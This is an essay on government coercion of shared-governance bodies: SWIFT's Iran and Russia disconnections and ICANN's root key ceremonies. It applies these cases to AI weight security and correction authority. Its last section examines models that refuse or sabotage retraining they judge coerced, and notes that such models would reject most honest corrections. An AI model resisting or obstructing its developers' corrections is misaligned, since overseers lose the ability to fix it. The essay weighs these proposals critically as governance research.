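On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran. The Treasury warned financial messaging providers to disconnect Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November or face sanctions, according to a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2018), an American group that campaigned for the cut-off. Britain, France and Germany, which had also signed the deal, wanted to save it. The EU had no sanctions that required SWIFT to disconnect these banks again, and in August it updated its "blocking statute", a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

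American and European law now conflicted. SWIFT risked American sanctions if it kept the Iranian banks and European penalties if it dropped them because of those sanctions.

The American threat applied to SWIFT and to the people who ran it. On 2 November the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told reporters that SWIFT was "no different than any other entity" and would face sanctions if it served the listed banks (transcript in Iran Watch, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*, 2018). But sanctions on SWIFT would have been awkward for the United States, whose own banks depend on the network. In response, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies pointed out that SWIFT's directors are individuals who represent shareholder banks, and that the law was broad enough to reach them.

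That law was section 220 of a 2012 Iran sanctions act, which Congress passed a few months after SWIFT had cut off the Iranian banks. Richard Goldberg, a former Senate staff member who helped design the sanctions, told the Washington Free Beacon that its drafters had "the banks on the board in mind" (*Top U.S. Banks Won't Commit to Ending Iranian Financial Access*). In August 2018, sixteen senators wrote to Mnuchin that they were encouraged by reports that the President would use the law against directors and the banks that employed them (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Leads Letter Urging Treasury Department to Cut Off Iranian Regime*, 2018). The penalties could have included asset freezes, according to PYMNTS (*SWIFT Caught Up In The Squeeze Over The Iran Deal*).

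SWIFT's directors also work at banks. If the Treasury punished a bank because its employee had helped keep Iran connected, the bank could lose far more than it would gain from Iranian business, so its managers would have good reason to tell the director how to vote. Russian officials had to find Google's local staff before they could threaten them, but American officials could put pressure on a director in Frankfurt or Tokyo because the director's bank needed dollars.

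On 5 November, the day the sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step "regrettable" and said it was acting for the stability and integrity of the global financial system. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access* noted that it did not mention American sanctions. SWIFT had reason to leave them out, because the blocking statute prohibited compliance with them and citing them would have meant admitting a violation. Its explanation may still have been indirectly true, since American sanctions on SWIFT would have threatened the stability of the financial system.

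niepelt.ch, an economist's blog, pointed out that the suspension seemed to contradict SWIFT's stated policy of following EU law. SWIFT has kept the two apart. On its website it lists the banks it has disconnected "for sanctions purposes" in 2012, 2022 and 2025, but leaves out 2018, which it describes elsewhere on the same page as "an isolated event".

### Why the blocking statute didn't protect SWIFT

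The blocking statute was meant to give European companies a reason to refuse American demands, but the penalties on the two sides were very unequal. EU member states set and enforce the penalties for breaking the statute, so punishing SWIFT would mostly have been up to Belgium. A large fine would have weakened a network that European banks use every day. The statute also lets a company ask the European Commission for permission to comply with American sanctions if refusing would seriously damage its interests. European governments don't appear to have punished SWIFT.

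The American penalty could have been ruinous, because a bank that loses access to the American financial system can't easily make or receive payments in dollars, and most large banks have customers who need to. Mnuchin threatened any institution that evaded the sanctions with the same penalty. So even if SWIFT had defied Washington, it might have carried few messages for Iran, because other banks would have been afraid to deal with Iranian ones.

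European companies had already reached this conclusion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said at the 2 November briefing that European firms of every size that did business with the United States had stopped dealing with Iran. He had an interest in making the sanctions look irresistible, but later events support his claim. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

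SWIFT's owners had little Iranian business left to defend in 2018, so they gave up little by agreeing. That makes the episode a less severe test of them than it first appears, and they might have fought harder over a country that mattered more to them. But a government coercing a group of owners can often choose a target that few of them care about.

Washington held back somewhat. According to Lawfare, Mnuchin reportedly opposed forcing Iran off the network completely, partly because this might encourage Europeans to build a replacement for SWIFT that the United States couldn't access. He also wanted to leave a channel for humanitarian payments, and banks that the Treasury had not listed could stay connected. A government that exploits others' dependence too often gives them a reason to end it. But replacing SWIFT's messages would not have been enough, because the banks on a European network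 would still have needed dollars.

### Russia in 2022: an open order under EU law

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU itself prohibited SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. It adopted the regulation on 1 March, and the ban took effect on 12 March, after a short period for the banks to wind down their business. Markets Media's *EU Excludes Key Russian Banks from SWIFT* (2022) reproduces the EU's announcement, which describes close coordination with the United States and Britain.

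SWIFT was no freer to refuse than in 2018, and arguably less free, but this order had a better claim to legitimacy. All 27 member governments had to agree to it, the EU published the names of the banks, and the banks could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. SWIFT could tell its customers exactly which law it was obeying. Russia's place in the forum of central banks didn't help it, since members share information but can't veto sanctions.

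The need for agreement also narrowed the order. At first the EU spared the banks that handled energy payments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Bars 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT, but Spares Those in Energy*. Several member states relied heavily on Russian gas and needed a way to pay for it. Europe's dependence therefore gave Russia some protection, even though Russia had no vote.

The EU has used the power more freely since then. It disconnected more banks later in 2022 and in 2025, and another 33 in July 2026, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС відключив 33 російські банки від SWIFT у межах нового пакета санкцій*. nra.lv's *Brisele grib atslēgt 60 Krievijas bankas no SWIFT* (2026) reported that the European Commission proposed disconnecting about 60 more on 23 November 2026.

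The July package also lets the EU act against countries that host cryptocurrency platforms used to evade the sanctions on Russia. A Commission spokeswoman said that such a country would in effect lose access to SWIFT, according to InternetUA's *ЄС може відключати від SWIFT країни, через які Росія обходить санкції* (2026). The EU had not used this measure when she spoke. It would affect people in a country that had not invaded anyone and had no say in the decision. Requiring 27 governments to agree protects their own citizens fairly well, but it protects outsiders only if at least one of those governments takes their side.

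### Many owners who need the same thing

In 2018 the United States could use a single threat against every SWIFT director whose bank handled dollars. SWIFT's ownership looks like a strong defence against a government that has to win over directors one at a time, because it would need 13 of the 25, from several countries. Adding directors from more countries would not have helped much against the American threat unless their banks could manage without the American financial system.

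The Treasury's subpoenas depended on records that SWIFT's American branch could produce, and SWIFT removed many of them from the United States by building a data centre in Switzerland. Moving its computers would not have protected SWIFT from the 2018 threat, because its members would still have needed dollars.

A group of institutions that shared authority over an AI model could have the same weakness. Suppose ten institutions in ten countries each had to approve any change to the model. An official who wanted to make a harmful change would have to persuade or frighten all ten. But the American government could threaten to cut off all ten at once if they ran their systems on American cloud services or needed American permission to buy advanced chips. The Chinese government could do the same if it supplied all ten.

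What each institution stood to lose would matter more than its nationality. A university that could keep operating after the United States cut it off might protect the model better than several large companies that could not. The university would also need to be able to check a proposed change itself, and much of the computing power for that now comes from the same few suppliers.

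## The internet's root signing key and its key holders from many countries

The volunteers who help guard the internet's root signing key have less to lose than SWIFT's directors, whose banks needed dollars. The 21 current holders come from 17 countries, and none of them may work for the organisations that run the key. At least three must normally attend in person before anyone can use the key. But the equipment is in the United States, and American organisations edit the records that the key protects, so an American court could probably get most of what it wanted without asking the key holders.

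### What the key certifies

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. The root zone, a small public file at the top of the system, lists about 1,400 top-level domains, such as .org, .com and .de, and gives the addresses of the servers responsible for each. When someone types example.org, a computer called a resolver, usually belonging to their internet provider, queries a root server to find .org's servers, then queries those servers to find example.org.

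The original design gave resolvers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forgery, so engineers later added digital signatures. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone's records with a key that it uses every day and replaces every three months. The root key signs Verisign's key but not the entries in the root zone. Resolvers that check signatures already hold the public half of the root key, which they can use to check Verisign's key. They can then use Verisign's key to check the entry for .org, and so on down to example.org.

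Someone who secretly copied the root key could certify a key of their own and use it to sign a false root zone that directed .org lookups to servers they controlled. They would still have to deliver the false answers to a victim's resolver, for example by controlling the network it uses. The key wouldn't let them read encrypted traffic or switch off the internet. They could deceive the many resolvers that don't check signatures without it.

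Refusing to use the key would do damage more slowly, because Verisign receives signatures in advance and would have at least 33 days' worth left if a ceremony failed. Once those ran out, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting the root zone.

### A key ceremony, step by step

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Its affiliate PTI manages the root key and publishes its procedures under an older name, IANA. The main rules are in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) and *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

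PTI keeps the key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and normally alternates between the two sites for four ceremonies a year. At each site, tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules store the key, sign with it internally, and release it only as an encrypted backup. The signing equipment has no network connection.

Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers. An officer takes home a metal key to a safe deposit box, but the box stays inside a safe at the site and contains the smart cards that activate the modules. The 14 officers in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* include people from Chile, Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka and Iceland, and only one from the United States. An ordinary ceremony goes like this:

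1. Two members of staff, an administrator and a witness, unlock the safe room together.
2. Two more members of staff, each responsible for a different safe, give access to the security module and the deposit boxes.
3. Three crypto officers open their boxes and take out their smart cards.
4. The administrator loads a file of Verisign's public keys from a portable drive. PTI checks the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with Verisign through a separate channel.
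5. The officers' cards go into the module one at a time and activate it.
6. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot of the coming quarter.
7. Staff switch the module off, and the cards and equipment go back into the safes in numbered, tamper-evident bags.

This takes seven people and usually three to four hours. PTI invites more than three officers in case of travel problems, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. The smart cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people.

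ICANN streams the ceremonies live. For the most recent one, in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides footage from three audit cameras, the script with the participants' notes, the signing logs and a copy of the computer's operating system. An expert anywhere can check what happened against the script. An outside accounting firm also audits the process every year, and IANA (2026) reports the sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

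Seven other volunteers protect against the loss of the modules. PTI stores encrypted backups of the root key at its sites, and any five of these seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. The holders keep their shares on smart cards in different parts of the world and must prove once a year that they still have them. Two of the holders are American and one is Chinese. Five dishonest holders couldn't use the root key without a backup from one of the American sites.

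PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5% of the people involved were dishonest, the chance of finding a complete group willing to collude would be less than one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of a site's seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, so reaching one in a million also depends on requiring four members of staff. The calculation works for bribery or theft, where each person decides separately, but not for an order to ICANN, which could make all four members of staff comply at once.

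### The key change in October 2026

On 11 October 2026 PTI switched to a new root key, for the second time since the first key began signing in 2010. It had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves accept a new key after it has been in the root zone, signed by the old key, for 30 days. In July 2026 ICANN said more than 95% of the resolvers reporting their status had accepted the new key.

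Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned. ICANN was also assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can return to it until then. Logs from the November ceremony show that it produced signed key sets both for returning to the old key and for going ahead with the new one.

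Like an iPhone checking Apple's signature, a resolver can't detect whether anyone forced ICANN to sign the new key. But the resolver's owner has some protection that users of an AI model lack. The new key is public for a month before the resolver trusts it, so people have time to object and the owner can reject the key.

### Who edits the root zone

ICANN and PTI are California non-profits with offices in Los Angeles, and Verisign is a Delaware corporation headquartered in Virginia. When the operator of .org wants to change its entry in the root zone, PTI checks the request. Verisign then makes the change, signs the new zone with its own key and sends it to the 12 organisations that run the root servers.

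The crypto officers take no part in this. They don't see the changes in advance, and they helped certify the key that Verisign will use at their last ceremony. A court could order PTI and Verisign to delete the entry for .ru, Russia's domain, and Verisign could sign the altered zone that afternoon without another ceremony.

Verisign's key is also easier to misuse secretly. Anyone who had it could forge answers from the root until Verisign replaced it, usually within three months. Verisign's rules require several people for access, none of whom may also help guard the root key. But the foreign volunteers don't protect Verisign's key, and Verisign's system signs the root zone every day with little human involvement.

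Even that would be more than most investigators need. Verisign also runs .com, and American courts have long ordered it to redirect individual .com addresses that prosecutors link to crime.

### Using the key without the key holders

In February 2020 a lock failed on one of the safes, and drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, according to Kühne's account on the website of Europe's internet registry. ICANN then made an exception to the attendance rules for the April ceremony, because the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. It moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, near its own staff, and the officers posted their metal keys there in sealed packages, as The Register reported. Staff stood in for four of the officers, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony produced nine months' worth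 of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again soon.

Staff had also considered drilling open the deposit boxes. They had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned, according to slides by ICANN (2020). The slides describe the worldwide spread of the key holders as "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such an emergency. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff may still film themselves drilling open the boxes and then sign without the officers, if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire.

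Letting staff open the officers' boxes in an emergency is sensible, because otherwise a closed border could eventually make the root zone unusable for much of the internet. But it means the officers don't have a real veto. If several refused to attend because a court had ordered ICANN to sign something improper, ICANN could decide not to wait for their consent, and staff could open their boxes and go ahead.

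PTI's practice statement also lists private keys as confidential information, and lets PTI disclose confidential information in response to a subpoena if it believes in good faith that it has to. This is probably standard legal wording, not written with the root key in mind. The modules would make it hard to hand the key over in usable form, but PTI does not promise in the statement to defy a court.

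### How the ceremony makes secret orders harder

A government that wanted ICANN to secretly certify a false key could hardly get this done at an ordinary ceremony, because foreign officers would be in the room, cameras would be running, and the extra signature would appear in the logs. It would need a separate, unannounced session. Staff would have to enter the safe room, open at least three boxes by force or with duplicate keys, and either leave a gap in the site's records or falsify them.

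The officers might find the evidence at their next visit, because a drilled lock is hard to hide and they can check the numbers on their sealed bags. An American judge could forbid ICANN's staff to talk about the order, as a judge did with Levison at Lavabit, but would have much more trouble silencing an officer who had gone home to Sweden or Brazil. The best reason for having foreign key holders seems to be that they can tell people about an American order, even though they can't stop ICANN from obeying it.

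But they might find out too late, because each officer attends only once or twice a year. The false key might also never appear in public if the government used it only to send forged answers to one target.

### The end of the American government's contract

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved each change before Verisign made it. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or group of governments replaced it. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the plan would help authoritarian states censor the internet, and four American states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. Verisign now maintains the root zone under a contract with ICANN.

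The US government thereby lost its power to approve each change and its ability to threaten to give the contract to someone else, both of which it could have used to apply pressure privately. It kept its ordinary legal power over organisations on American soil. An official who wants a change to the root zone now needs a law or a court order, which is harder than privately pressing a contractor and easier for ICANN to challenge.

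A court had considered such an order two months before the contract ended. Some victims of terrorism and their families, who had won large judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea, asked American courts to seize those countries' internet domains from ICANN as payment. The D.C. Circuit refused in August 2016, in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*. It assumed for the sake of argument that a country's domain could be property, but thought a transfer would harm the many people who relied on these domains and could damage confidence in ICANN. The American government supported ICANN in the case.

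The decision favored ICANN, but the court based it on the harm to other people, not on any lack of power to give ICANN orders. A court might decide differently if the government itself asked for a domain's removal during a war and relied on a national security statute.

If .ru disappeared from the root zone, people would notice within hours, because anyone can download the zone and compare it with the previous day's. Internet providers abroad could restore the missing entry on their own resolvers. Governments that no longer trusted ICANN could set up a rival root, and the same name might then lead to different places in different countries. The threat of a rival root probably protects the root zone from American orders better than the key holders do. The United States benefits from a single internet and would risk losing it by using its power over ICANN too openly.

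### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains, help cancel the security certificates of websites under those domains, and shut down root servers in Russia. He hoped to hinder Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He said that ICANN had to stay neutral and keep the internet working, whatever the provocation. Its international community's policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. ICANN also had no power to revoke the certificates, and independent organisations ran most of the root servers. He added that people needed broad internet access to get reliable information, and that acting against one country would destroy trust in the whole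 system.

Marby had good reasons to refuse. Removing .ru would have cut off independent Russian websites along with the state's, and it would have shown every government that ICANN could be persuaded to remove a country. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and Washington did not order ICANN to agree. SWIFT had also turned down requests to disconnect Russian banks before the EU ordered it to. ICANN has shown that it can turn down a sympathetic request, but it has not yet faced a similar order from the US government.

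### What would have to differ for a model's weights

The ceremony protects the root key well against a few insiders who want to use it secretly, but poorly against an open order to ICANN or Verisign, because the institution can replace the volunteers or edit the zone without touching the root key. A developer that copied the ceremony would have the same weakness and some further problems.

The root key takes up about a kilobyte, and PTI uses it on a few afternoons a year. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, take up about a billion times as much space and may be in use on thousands of chips around the clock. Nobody can keep them in a safe or gather three officers each time someone asks the model a question.

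Developers could use a ceremony for something rarer, such as approving a new version of a model. The holders would sign a hash of the new weights, and the servers would run only weights with a valid signature. Somebody other than the developer would have to control that check, because a coerced developer that owns the servers could remove it. The root key has this protection because resolvers all over the world check its signatures, and ICANN can't make them stop.

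The holders would also need to understand what they were signing. In a root ceremony, they can check that the file, which contains little besides public keys, is the one Verisign sent. A hash of a model's weights can show that nobody has altered the weights since testing, but not whether someone trained a backdoor into the model beforehand. The holders would need time and computing power to test each version, and they might still miss a backdoor.

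Stolen model weights would be much harder to deal with than a stolen root key, because the developer has no way to revoke them. If someone stole the root key, PTI would aim to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours, and resolvers could stop trusting the old key once their owners had updated them.

Strong protection for the root key doesn't stop Verisign from changing the zone. Similarly, a developer could still change the standing instructions and filters around a model whose weights were strongly protected. The holders would have to approve those changes too, which could be difficult because developers may want to make them several times a week.

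## Proposals to stop a coerced developer from being enough

Even if outsiders had to sign each new version of a model, as the root key's volunteers sign off on Verisign's keys, the developer would still hold the weights, and its government could force it to run or retrain an unsigned copy. Some researchers therefore propose dividing the weights so that no company could use them alone, while others propose dividing the decisions among institutions. A developer could also train its model to refuse unlawful orders, or spread copies so widely that coercing the developer would achieve little.

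### Cutting a model into pieces

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, looked for a way to make several parties consent every time anyone ran or trained a model. Cryptography could do this but was far too slow for large networks, so they proposed giving each party some of the weights. A neural network processes its input in layers. Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. One step of training then goes like this:

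1. Alice runs an example through her layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
2. Bob runs them through his layers, measures the error in the answer, and works out how to change his layers to reduce it.
3. Bob sends Alice the information she needs to adjust her layer too.

If a model is split between Alice in Canada and Bob in Japan, neither government can use it by coercing its own resident, unless that government can rebuild the missing piece. To find out how hard that would be, Martic and colleagues trained several networks, wiped part of each one, and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. They assumed the attacker had all the training data, as a government that had captured a developer probably would.

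For two image-recognition networks, full recovery took about 40% of the original training, and partial recovery often took much less. The size of the missing piece made little difference. Game-playing agents were harder to rebuild, because an agent with a missing layer plays too badly to gather useful experience. However, one agent recovered much more easily when it could learn from its stored past games.

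Rebuilding may cost less than this, since Martic and colleagues tried only a few methods and thought much faster ones probably existed. Even 40% of the training cost might not deter a large state that badly wanted the model.

Alice and Bob also reveal a good deal to each other through the activations. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the activations from a single batch of 32 examples to copy a hidden adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a public model. The copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Copying whole layers of a secret model would be harder, but Alice and Bob exchange activations at every step of training.

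A newer scheme keeps changing the pieces so that an attacker can't collect them one at a time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), the holders of neighbouring pieces share a new random matrix T every 30 seconds. If V is the last set of weights in one piece and U is the first set in the next, they replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The changes cancel, because

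(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU.

The model therefore gives the same answers, but neighbouring pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. In a test on a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker with mismatched pieces still needed at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. The changes slowed the model's answers by about 3%. All the tests were simulations on one machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. If a government could seize a full set of pieces at the same moment, they would still fit together.

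Splitting also affects who can halt the model. If each piece has only one holder, any holder can stop the model by refusing to take part, and so any holder's government can stop it too. Giving each piece to several holders prevents this, but then the model runs as long as one copy of every piece stays online. Long (2024) worries that participants who earn money from a model would be reluctant to withdraw even if it became dangerous (*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*).

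Long works for Pluralis Research, a company developing such networks, and expects their openness and shared governance to reduce the risks from AI overall. But Long and colleagues concede that their newer scheme would also stop people from inspecting or disabling the weights. That is a serious drawback in a protection against coercion, because safety researchers want correction authority mainly so that somebody can stop a model that goes wrong.

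### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Cryptographic methods protect the weights better than splitting does, because a party's share reveals nothing about them. In secure multi-party computation, a weight of 7 might become two random-looking numbers that add up to 7, such as 52 for Alice and −45 for Bob. The parties can add secret numbers by each adding their own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

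Homomorphic encryption instead lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without reading them. Several parties can each hold part of the decryption key, so that nobody can read the weights unless enough of them cooperate. In 2018 Martic and colleagues estimated that each multiplication needs more than 24 times the usual computing resources with multi-party computation, and more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption.

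Both methods have improved, but neither is close to practical for a leading model:

- Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, report that the first multi-party system to run a model with 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). A 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.
- Two servers can process 128 tokens with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 1.1 seconds, according to Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*. They exchange almost 0.8 gigabytes of data to do it.
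- Under homomorphic encryption, the smallest GPT-2 takes 544 seconds to generate one token on a powerful Nvidia chip, as Kanpak and Unat (2026) found in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*.
- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a 128-token input through a model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

Adding parties makes multi-party computation even slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time to run a small neural network from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay, which holders in five countries would also have.

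Most of this research is also about protecting the user's prompt from the company running the model. In Kanpak and Unat's system the server can read the weights, and Ma and colleagues treat them as public by default. Hiding the weights from their own developer would require more communication, because the parties must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers but not to multiply a secret number by a public one.

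Training under encryption is at an even earlier stage. Xie and colleagues describe their system as the first to fine-tune a language model entirely within multi-party computation, and its accuracy came within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. But the model was small by current standards, its main weights were public, and only the adapter was secret. One party also received the finished adapter and could use it however it liked, so holders who wanted lasting control would have to keep the result divided among themselves.

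The security proofs also assume that the parties don't collude. Xie and colleagues, for example, need a third party that supplies random numbers and colludes with neither of the other two. A government that can compel all the parties can order them to combine their shares. Cryptography therefore helps against state coercion only if the shares are held in different places, so that no single government can reach them all.

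Special hardware is much faster. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that even the machine's owner can't look inside. Zhou and colleagues report that using one slows most queries by less than 7% on recent Nvidia chips. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the British government's AI Safety Institute supplied secret questions about biology. The evaluation took under two hours in an enclave, and neither side saw the other's material.

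A developer could use similar hardware to require several institutions' approval before a new version of a model would start. The institutions would all have to trust the chipmaker, however, and Nvidia is an American company.

None of these methods works if the developer has an ordinary copy of the weights, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. The parties would therefore need to share control from the start of training, which for now they could do through splitting or enclaves but not encryption. The developer would also have to agree. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic and hardware protections against a company that runs a model, and customers couldn't adopt any of them without the company's help. A law could require developers to use such protections, but the government writing it might prefer to keep its own influence.

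### Where the decision-makers would be

Institutions could share decisions about a model without dividing its weights. How well this protects against a government depends heavily on whether the people involved are in different countries or only in different offices in the same country.

| Arrangement | Who would share decisions | Where they would be |
|---|---|---|
| International AI venture | Member governments and their appointees | Different countries, though the main computers might be in one |
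| Open global investment | Directors, shareholders and the host government | Shareholders in many countries, the company mainly in one |
| Centralised state project | Project leaders, an expert board, auditors and the legislature | Different offices of one state |
| Company trust | Trustees, directors and founders | Different bodies under one country's law |

### An international venture

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a joint project by a group of countries to the other feasible options. Compared with regulated private companies, a single project might reduce racing and get more help from governments with security, but it would also concentrate power. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, but it would be harder to set up and could stall in the Security Council.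 Forethought's main worries about its proposal are that nobody has much experience with such an arrangement and that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions.

The location of the weights probably matters more for coercion than the number of seats on the board. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of allied states and companies led by the United States, and notes that members may want to hold the weights. If every member had a full copy, the American government couldn't cut them off, but each could retrain its copy without asking the others. If the only copy were in the United States, the American government could seize it regardless of the partnership's rules. Giving each member only one part of the model would avoid both problems, but any member could then halt the model.

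Members could at least make secret changes harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes that countries recognise one another's attestations (cryptographic proofs of what software a machine is running) and set up a shared authority to check them. If the host government secretly replaced the model, inspectors in other countries could notice that the proof no longer matched the version they had approved. They couldn't force the host to restore the old version, but they could tell their own governments and stop using the new one.

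A host government might ignore a treaty in an emergency, but it would then be acting openly against several allies, which is a bigger step than privately pressuring a company. That seems to be the best reason to prefer a venture of this kind, provided its members are strong enough for the host to care what they think.

### Companies with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests letting one or more companies develop advanced AI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. His proposal has five parts: wide international shareholding, a lower risk that a government will seize the company, stronger corporate governance, a framework of rules set by government, and whatever international agreements prove useful and feasible.

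The strongest argument for the proposal, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that it relies on property rights, which people have tested far more thoroughly than any newly designed institution. A separate company can also refuse something its government wants, whereas a government project has no outside owner to object. If foreign pension funds and governments owned much of the company, seizing it would harm them and damage the host country's reputation with investors.

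But governments usually coerce a company without seizing it. If a government orders a company to alter its model, the shareholders keep their shares, which might even rise if the order came with a large contract. In June 2026 Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave it another reason to settle with Washington. SWIFT had thousands of owners in many countries and still gave in to pressure in 2018. Most shareholders bought their shares to make money, and although they can vote for braver directors, they can't protect those directors from arrest.

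Bostrom's plan therefore looks more useful against nationalisation than against pressure to modify a model. It would help more if foreign shareholders also had a technical veto over changes, but a foreign government with a large stake could then use the veto for its own purposes.

### Boards and trustees in one country

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for when the state itself develops the model. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Technical staff, as well as leaders, could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could formally dissent from a decision anonymously through a representative, and each dissent would have to be resolved.

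These measures would make it harder for one official to misuse the project. Staff would report dangerous capabilities to the board, the auditors and a separate risk team, so the official would have to silence several groups. But all of them would work for the same state. If the President and Congress both wanted a harmful change, they could replace the board or take away its powers. People in other countries would have no representative.

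A company trust can protect a developer from its investors and managers. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trustees could therefore back directors who refused a profitable but harmful government contract. However, the trust's terms can change, and the seven co-founders control just over half of the votes on almost everything else through a company of their own.

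Forethought's *AGI and World Government* doubts that corporate governance can restrain political power, because nobody designed it or tested it for that. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the company had very powerful AI. Coercion adds a simpler problem, which is that a secret order may forbid the chief executive to tell the trustees, so they would have no chance to veto compliance.

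Even fully informed trustees could not legally overrule a court, but they could make the company pursue its appeals, replace an executive who gave in too quickly, and insist on publishing whatever the law allowed. To do more, the trust would need some members abroad and a technical control that stopped any new version of a model from running without their approval.

### A model that refuses unlawful orders

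The executive branch depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse illegal orders and may face prosecution if they don't. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that this protection could disappear if obedient AI systems took over their work. LawAI supports law-following AI, meaning systems that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates the original proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, compares such systems to human agents, who remain bound by the law when they act for someone else.

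The American government has asked for something similar. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 says that AI used by national security agencies must be "steerable, and controllable" and must follow applicable laws, policies and guidance. These requirements conflict when an official tries to steer a system into breaking the law. Officials can also rewrite the policies and guidance themselves.

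Conditional corrigibility concerns changes to the model itself, whereas law-following AI mostly concerns the model's tasks. In one version, the model would accept a correction only if its original designers would have wanted that correction if they had known all the relevant facts. A captured developer couldn't rely on such a model to help retrain itself. This will matter more as AI systems do more of the work of training new models, because an obedient system would replace engineers who might have refused.

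The developer's engineers can still retrain a model that declines to help, perhaps with an older model's assistance, so refusing only delays them. A model that sabotaged the retraining would no longer be corrigible, and a model with bad values could block its own correction in the same way.

A model that refuses corrections it flags as coerced would often refuse honest ones too. Suppose that one correction in 1,000 is coerced, and that the model detects 95% of coerced corrections but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It would refuse about 21 of every 1,000 corrections, and about 20 of those would be honest. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever coercion is rare. An urgent repair might also look suspicious, because a few engineers would be working at night and keeping quiet about a flaw that attackers could exploit.

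Supporters can reply that the model should only refuse to help with a change, never resist it. A mistaken refusal would then only delay a repair, because the engineers could finish it themselves. The model could also accept every order to halt, since a wrongful halt is usually easier to reverse than a secret change. This seems much safer than letting the model resist its developer, but it would still let a determined government get its change eventually.

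Unlawful orders can also look lawful. A government that wants something improper will usually cite a statute, and the legal fights over Anthropic's supply-chain label took federal judges months. A model has to decide within seconds and can't check whether what it has been told is true. LawAI also acknowledges that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. In a country with repressive laws, a law-following model might help enforce them.

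LawAI proposes that Congress approve particular AI systems before the executive branch uses them in sensitive areas such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. The approval could specify who may use the system and which modifications are allowed. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system would face civil or criminal penalties, and so would companies that knowingly helped them.

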